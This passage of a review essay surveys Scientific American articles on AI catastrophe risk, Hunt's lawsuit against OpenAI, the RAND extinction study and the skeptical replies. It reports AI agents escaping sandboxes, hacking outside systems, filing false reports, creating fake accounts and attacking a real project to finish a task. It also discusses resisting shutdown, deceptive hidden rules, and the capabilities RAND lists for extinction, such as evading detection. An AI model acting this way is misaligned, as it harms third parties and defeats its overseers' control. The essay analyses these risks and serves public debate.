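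OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, though for much less time than Hunt wanted. The company reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. In terms of the model above, safety work made building less likely for eleven days. OpenAI then resumed with new safeguards. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Hunt could fairly argue that these safeguards allowed the building to continue.

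Hunt had asked for a worldwide halt lasting as long as the debate on safety took. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a law under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training. METR estimates that AI time horizons now double every 3.6 months, which is longer than Amodei's proposed wait.

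### AI and nuclear weapons

"Has AI Already Brought Us the Terminator Future?" describes a danger that does not require superintelligence. Armed forces want AI because it can take in information and reach decisions faster than people. Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy defense secretary, said in late 2023 that the Pentagon was adopting AI quickly because "it improves our decision advantage". Hunt fears that the pressure to decide faster than an enemy will bring AI into nuclear command as well. He cites principles signed by the former senator Sam Nunn, which call for giving leaders more time to decide in a crisis and warn that AI can "dangerously compress decision time".

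Hunt also interviewed Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, the company that wrote the State Department report. Harris did not see AI in nuclear launch decisions as a near-term threat, and he thought governments were less likely to give AI control over nuclear weapons than over conventional ones. But he accepted that AI-generated disinformation could change this. A government that feared being fooled by fake evidence of an attack might conclude that a machine would judge the evidence better than its own officers.

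Hunt also worries that nobody can predict how an AI would act in a crisis. He asks whether it might be as hawkish as the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1950 favored bombing the Soviet Union before it could build up its own arsenal. The example shows that humans can be hawkish too, but also that human leaders can decide not to follow such advice.

The article calls for "robust laws" to keep humans in nuclear decision-making but does not say what they should contain. A law requiring a person to approve every launch would achieve little if that person had three minutes and saw only an AI's summary of the evidence. Nunn's principle of allowing more time for a decision addresses this problem more directly. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement was not a law.

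### From the Hawaii legislature to federal court

Hunt is a public policy lawyer who lives in Hawaii. For two years he worked with state legislators on bills to create an Office of AI Safety and to apply the precautionary principle to AI, which means acting before harm occurs because it may be too late afterward. The bills died early, and in "Why I'm Suing OpenAI" he wrote, "I'm at the end of my rope."

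On May 6, 2025, Hunt sued OpenAI in federal court in Honolulu, representing himself. He asked the court to keep the company's products out of Hawaii until OpenAI could show that it had comprehensive safety measures in place. He also asked for an immediate temporary order, but that request lapsed when he replaced his complaint on May 22.

The new complaint made five claims under state law. Three alleged that OpenAI had sold a defective product, designed it negligently and failed to warn people of its risks. The fourth was public nuisance, which means unreasonable interference with rights that the public shares. The fifth relied on the public trust doctrine, under which Hawaii must protect its natural resources. Hunt's article lists only the first four.

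In the article, Hunt says he wants a pause rather than a permanent ban. One of his conditions for ending it is that OpenAI restore its promise to devote 20 percent of its resources to alignment and safety research. The demand is odd because he had argued about eighteen months earlier that such research only enables the danger. Hunt explains that he is holding the company to standards it had publicly endorsed. Leike had by then left OpenAI, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which supports Hunt's charge that the company had broken its promise.

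The article also makes a small mistake about a 2023 statement on extinction risk that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman signed. Hunt says the statement compared AI to climate change and pandemics, but the sentence he then quotes in full mentions pandemics and nuclear war, not climate change.

On June 17, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that Hunt had not alleged a sufficient injury and that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). OpenAI also said that regulating AI is a political question, which courts must leave to Congress and the president. Hunt replied that Congress had left states free to regulate AI, as MLex reported in *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI* (2025). The Senate had just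 removed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

### Why the court dismissed the case

The US District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for OpenAI in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025) on September 17, 2025. The judge based the ruling on standing, a plaintiff's right to bring a case to court. Plaintiffs in federal court must show that they have suffered or are about to suffer a concrete and personal injury, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a ruling in their favor would probably remedy it.

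The judge found Hunt's alleged injuries too speculative, because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". The judge emphasized phrases in the complaint such as "could face" and "may misappropriate". Hunt had written that AI could disrupt professional jobs and tourism, misrepresent Hawaiian culture and spread misinformation, but he did not claim that any of this had happened to him or was about to.

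The judge also found that the injuries were not personal, because Hunt had not shown that AI would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. Hunt argued that his expertise and long campaign for AI safety gave him standing, and he cited Hawaii Supreme Court decisions. The judge answered that federal courts apply a stricter test, which requires a personal stake regardless of expertise.

Finally, an order against OpenAI would not have solved the problem, because other companies with comparable AI systems could have kept operating in Hawaii. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 case in which the Supreme Court let a state sue over greenhouse gases even though new rules might do little to slow global warming. The district court found that case different because Congress had specifically authorized that kind of lawsuit.

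The judge did not rule on whether AI is dangerous or decide the political question argument, but noted that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks. The standing rules are poorly suited to the harm Hunt fears most, human extinction. Extinction would affect everyone alike, so nobody could claim a special injury, and by the time it was "certainly impending" a lawsuit might be useless. Acting before that point, as the precautionary principle recommends, is more naturally the work of a legislature, where Hunt had already failed.

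### The amended complaint and a new lawsuit

The judge permanently dismissed the public trust claim because the doctrine binds the state, not private companies, but gave Hunt until October 8 to rewrite the other four claims. On October 9 the judge ordered OpenAI to respond to an amended complaint and a new request for an injunction, according to Law360's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). Law360 calls the plaintiff "a woman", but the court, defendant and dates match Hunt's case. A week later, Mealey's reported in *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025) that OpenAI had repeated its earlier objections that the harms still lay in the future and that banning one company would not prevent them. Published reports do not make clear how the judge ruled.

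The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen and three other organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in November 2026. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which sets out their case, begins by alleging that hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their protected environments in July 2026 and hacked an outside online platform, and that OpenAI did not find out for days. It also alleges that AI agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

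The new case avoids some weaknesses of Hunt's. It relies on past incidents instead of possible future ones and names five leading developers instead of one. The plaintiffs chose a California state court, where the federal standing test does not apply. But to sue under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the conduct they are suing over.

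## The skeptical articles and the balance of the magazine's coverage

Scientific American has published about as many articles that play down the danger of an AI catastrophe as warn of one. Michael Shermer (2017), the publisher of Skeptic magazine, wrote an early skeptical article, *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, nine months after Russell's essay. He was responding to Bostrom's book and the public warnings of Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates.

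### Failed doomsdays and the time to prepare

Shermer first describes the fear of advanced AI, quoting a 2008 calculation by Yudkowsky that a brain running a million times faster than a human one would do a year of human thinking in 31 seconds. Hunt's unsourced million-fold figure may come from this calculation.

Shermer then objects that every doomsday story depends on a long series of conditions and fails if any one of them is not met. He borrows an example from the engineer Alan Winfield, in which people must build AI equal to a human, the AI must fully understand how it works, make itself superintelligent, and start consuming resources, and people must fail to shut it off. Winfield called the result improbable, though not impossible.

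The probability of the whole chain depends on the odds of each link. If each of the five links has a 50 percent chance once the earlier ones hold, the chain has about a 3 percent chance (0.5⁵). If each has a 90 percent chance, the figure is 59 percent. Even a 3 percent chance of everyone dying would be alarming. One link also turned out to be unnecessary, because AI models now help to build their successors even though neither the models nor their makers fully understand how they work.

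Shermer also thought that slow progress would leave time to add checks at every stage. He quoted Google's Eric Schmidt, who asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and expected them to turn the computers off. This view was reasonable in 2017, when Russell too had written of "probably decades", but it is much less reasonable given the pace of progress that METR measured in 2026. Humans noticed what Mythos 5 had done in AISI's test only after it had attacked a real software project.

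Shermer's best-known argument is the "zero percent historical success rate of apocalyptic predictions". But nobody could ever observe any other rate, because no one would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. The failures also prove less than they seem to. If 100 comparable predictions have all failed, a standard statistical rule gives an upper limit of about 3 percent on the true success rate, with 95 percent confidence (3 divided by 100). And AI is not really comparable to a comet or a prophecy. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, notes that some ancient cataclysms might have wiped people out had they happened today, and that human technology has since added new threats.

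The record is still a good reason to distrust anyone who confidently predicts when the world will end. Shermer's conclusion was modest, as the "Yet" in his title suggests. He thought people had plenty of time to build fail-safe systems. OpenAI's 35-second cutoff, built nine years later, is one such system.

### Whether AI needs a will to dominate

Shermer's other objections concern psychology. He quotes the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and the science writer Michael Chorost, who argued that an AI that wanted anything would be open to reward and punishment. Pinker returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a long Quillette essay partly about "the difference between AI safety and AI doom".

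The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made Pinker's point more carefully in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), on Scientific American's former blog network. They argued that intelligence helps an animal survive but does not produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do", and that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, which AI did not. They also noted that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and cooperate without clear hierarchies, and that among several species the urge to dominate seems more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence.

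Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence does not supply a goal, but their conclusion that it will therefore serve whatever goals people set overlooks how a machine might pursue those goals. Russell's coffee robot has no wish to rule, yet it resists being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. Mythos 5 likewise attacked a real project to complete a task it had been given. Shermer's own magazine, Skeptic, has since published an article that describes a general problem-solving machine as "an agent in its own right".

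Chorost's point is better than it looks, because developers do train models with rewards. But a penalty works only on conduct the trainer detects, so it can teach a model either to behave well or to hide what it does.

### Hanna and Bender on present harms

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

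Alex Hanna, a researcher at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender responded that August in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). They saw the statement as an industry maneuver. They argued that while executives talk about the apocalypse, AI already contributes to wrongful arrests, expands surveillance, discriminates in housing and health care, and helps employers underpay workers. It also depends on contractors who label disturbing material for low pay. Hanna and Bender wanted policymakers to rely on research into those harms, and described the voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 as toothless.

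These harms are easier for a regulator to address because they have already happened. A court can examine a wrongful arrest, whereas Hunt's lawsuit failed because his injuries were still in the future. In October 2026, Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported on a newer harm, deepfakes in the US midterm campaign, including a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. Researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 percent did not disclose it. Some only replaced stock footage, but the fabricated monologue is the kind of synthetic misinformation that Hanna and Bender feared.

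Hanna and Bender are less convincing when they say that concern about extinction draws attention away from these problems. They give no example of a regulator dropping a discrimination case to work on extinction. The same rules would also often address both kinds of harm. Hanna and Bender complain that outsiders cannot inspect OpenAI's training data, and a law that opened AI companies to independent scrutiny would help people investigate either bias or dangerous capabilities.

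Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that advanced AI could pose extreme risks but favors addressing more urgent harms first, partly because researchers have limited resources. That order is reasonable if the extreme risks are far off, which was easier to believe in July 2025, when Brookings cited evidence that AI progress had slowed.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh doubts that the two kinds of harm are separate. In her "accumulative" scenario, which The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* compares to boiling a frog, smaller AI harms gradually weaken society until a crisis brings an irreversible collapse. She sees no inherent reason to think this is less likely than a sudden takeover. If she is right, fighting disinformation also helps reduce existential risk.

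Bender has not softened her position. Horgan (2026), in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, reported on a talk she gave in April 2026 and on *The AI Con*, the book she and Hanna published in 2025. Bender and Hanna treat warnings of doom as clever advertising, since they imply that AI has extraordinary powers and that its makers are the heroes who will save everyone. This may explain why some executives give such warnings. It does not explain the warning from Hinton, who left Google to give it, and a claim that helps a company's sales can still be true.

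### Whether language models can reason

Hanna and Bender also argued on technical grounds that language models have no understanding of their text, "let alone the ability to reason", and compared them to "enormous Magic 8 Balls". If they are right, the all-powerful machine is a fantasy. They dismissed the "Sparks" paper on GPT-4, which Hunt had used as evidence three months earlier in the same magazine, as "junk science". By this they meant research that others cannot reproduce, that is shielded by trade secrecy, that is full of hype, and that does not measure what it is supposed to.

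Some of this criticism was fair. Martínez's later work on the bar exam showed how misleading a headline score for GPT-4 could be. Secrecy is also still a problem. In 2026, Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's assessment. But a lack of good evidence that models can reason doesn't show that they can't.

Mathematics has since provided much better evidence. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption in computer science about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The proof included a version checked line by line by a computer, as computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that its model had found the core of a separate refutation with no human input.

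These results answer two of Hanna and Bender's objections. The first was that nobody could test, without seeing a model's training data, whether it solves new problems. That is true of exam questions, but the solution to an open problem cannot be in the data because nobody had found it. The second was that fluent text fools people into seeing sense that isn't there. A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, however fluently it is written.

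Bender could still say that the machine understands nothing, if understanding requires more than getting the right answer for valid reasons. But the systems can work out long chains of steps that no person had worked out before, and that ability is what matters for judging danger. The Magic 8 Ball comparison fails to account for it, whether or not the systems understand anything.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

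Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, was also skeptical. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025) describes how he, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". They tried to disprove it by looking for such a scenario. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the collapse of civilization as extinction.

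The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. Vermeer's article summarizes the results, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes at length from the full report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*.

| Threat | What AI might do | RAND's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Make launch decisions that a government has handed to it, deceive leaders, or seize control of weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction |
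| Pathogens | Design and spread diseases, then reach isolated survivors | Not possible to rule out |
| Climate | Organize secret mass production of extremely potent greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, but AI's role is unclear |

Vermeer writes that even detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors, since they could not irradiate all usable farmland and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. However, Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) reports that a Lancet study in October 2026 named nuclear war, along with malicious use of AI, as an extinction threat this century, though an unlikely one.

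The climate result is the most surprising. The RAND team called deliberate heating of the planet "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as quoted in The Sociable, although they could not say how AI would be instrumental. The hypothesis denies only a *conclusive* threat, so inconclusive findings do not refute it. The pandemic finding was inconclusive, because RAND could not tell whether a pandemic was a likely route to extinction.

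### The arithmetic of a nearly perfect pathogen

Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, while a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The calculation assumes that the disease reaches everybody. More generally:

Survivors = N × (1 − e × d)

If a disease reached all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people and killed 99.99 percent of them, 820,000 would survive. If it killed everyone it reached but missed one person in a hundred, 82 million would survive. Reach therefore limits a pandemic more than deadliness does, which is why RAND concluded that an AI would have to hunt down isolated communities afterwards. To leave only 5,000 people alive, disease alone would have to reach everyone and kill about 99.99994 percent of them.

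However, the 820,000 survivors would be scattered. A city of 10 million would have about 1,000 and a town of 10,000 would have one. The RAND report acknowledges that such a small population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. It also notes that an attacker could combine methods, for instance by using nuclear weapons where survivors gathered, so the pathogen would not need to be as deadly.

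RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

1. The objective of causing it.
2. Control of important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to keep running without human maintainers.
4. The ability to persuade or deceive people and to avoid detection.

The first is a motive rather than a capability, so it brings back the question of what AI would want, which Vermeer had set aside. However, a human could supply the motive. The third is an obstacle today, because an AI that killed the people who run power stations would soon shut down too, but better robots would weaken that protection. Mythos 5's fake accounts were a crude attempt at the fourth.

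RAND's findings apply only to the methods its team studied. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) still lists Bostrom's imaginary paper clip maximizer among researchers' scenarios. The maximizer turns the Earth into factories and kills people as a side effect. It would not need the goal of causing extinction, but it would need vastly more physical power than any AI has.

### Losing control without dying out

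The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, replied to RAND's report a month later in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argued that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. That is roughly 0.01 percent of the population, compared with the 99.99 percent in Vermeer's example. The group added that once an AI had taken control, it could kill the remaining people by any method and at any speed.

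The comparison leaves out the German army, which had already invaded and could enforce the surrender. An AI would need robots or human helpers to enforce one. The Observatory suggests an AI could hire people with stolen money or manipulate them through the media, but admits that this is speculative. Its main point still holds, because lasting rule by a machine would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

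Vermeer's question is therefore narrow. A plague that killed all but 820,000 people would not count as extinction, though it would be the worst event in history. RAND (2024) used a wider test in an assessment of global catastrophic risks for the US government, which listed AI with asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and severe climate change.

Vermeer argues against shutting AI down. According to the Observatory, RAND's recommendations also discourage a precautionary pause and favor safety research mainly where it would be worthwhile anyway. Hunt wanted a pause and did not want safety research limited in this way. Vermeer is also skeptical of forecasts that put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) similarly says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

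Vermeer makes one small error, dating the extinction statement to 2024 instead of 2023, and it remained when the magazine printed his article that September.

### Another warning and two other fears

Among the articles considered here, the only full warnings in the magazine's opinion section since 2017 are by Hunt and the philosopher Marcus Arvan. Arvan's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025) compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell the truth, and the other is to tell the truth until the model gains power at a set moment, and then lie. Tests run before that moment fit both rules equally well, so they can't show which one the model has learned.

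Arvan's logic is sound, but it applies equally to things people have good reason to trust. Every observation so far also fits the theory that a particular bridge will hold until midnight and then collapse, yet engineers can reject that theory because they know how bridges work and what would make one fail. Researchers who understood the inside of a model well enough might be able to reject a hidden rule for similar reasons. Arvan thinks they never will, and would instead control AI the way societies control people, through police, armies and social pressure. That would help only while people were stronger than the AI.

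Two other authors agree that AI is dangerous but fear something different. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits, in *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* (2023), expects people to lose the ability to make judgments as they leave more of them to machines. He objected to comparing AI with nuclear weapons and pandemics because he thought it was nowhere near able to do that kind of damage. He wrote that AI lacked independent access to enough critical infrastructure and was far from being able to plan the subgoals that a scheme requires. His doubt about planning is now outdated, since Mythos 5 created fake accounts as a step toward another goal.

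In *AI Doesn't Threaten Humanity. Its Owners Do*, Joseph Jones (2024), who teaches media ethics, blames companies that use AI to study and exploit people's weaknesses. He cites Facebook, which used AI to keep people on the platform with provocative content. Jones has a strong case about ownership, but a change of owner would not by itself fix a machine that pursues the wrong goal.

### What ran online and in print

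The table lists these articles with Russell's and Hunt's. It omits Hunt's article on AI's energy use, which does not concern loss of control.

| Date | Author | Position | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Russell | Warning: badly chosen goals | Print, p. 58 |
| March 2017 | Shermer | Skeptical: there is time to prepare | Print, p. 77 |
| September 26, 2019 | Zador and LeCun | Skeptical: no drive to dominate | Web |
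| May 2023 | Hunt | Warning: pause AI development | Web |
| July 12, 2023 | Eisikovits | Skeptical: AI erodes human abilities instead | Web, from The Conversation |
| August 12, 2023 | Hanna and Bender | Skeptical: present harms are the real ones | Web; print in February 2024, p. 69 |
| Winter 2023–24 | Hunt | Warning: safety research makes things worse | Web |
| 2024 | Hunt | Warning: AI in nuclear command | Web |
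| May 6, 2024 | Jones | Skeptical: fear AI's owners | Web |
| January 27, 2025 | Arvan | Warning: nobody can verify alignment | Web |
| May 6, 2025 | Vermeer | Mixed: extinction very hard, not impossible | Web; print in September 2025, p. 73 |
| Summer 2025 | Hunt | Warning: sue OpenAI | Web |

That makes six warnings, five skeptical articles and one mixed article. Hunt wrote four of the six warnings, so the skeptical side has more authors. The web pages for Hunt's articles list no print issue, so they apparently ran only online. Russell's article is the only warning in the table that appeared in print. It ran in the same issue as Scientific American's *The Rise of AI* (2016), a set of articles on the field's revival. The three later print articles were by Shermer, Hanna and Bender, and Vermeer.

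The decision to reprint Hanna and Bender's article and Vermeer's but not Hunt's could reflect the editors' preferences, space, timing or the magazine's usual practice of running opinion articles online. The near-even split between warnings and skepticism is not evidence of an editorial policy, and neither the articles nor the magazine's submission rules mention any plan to balance the two.
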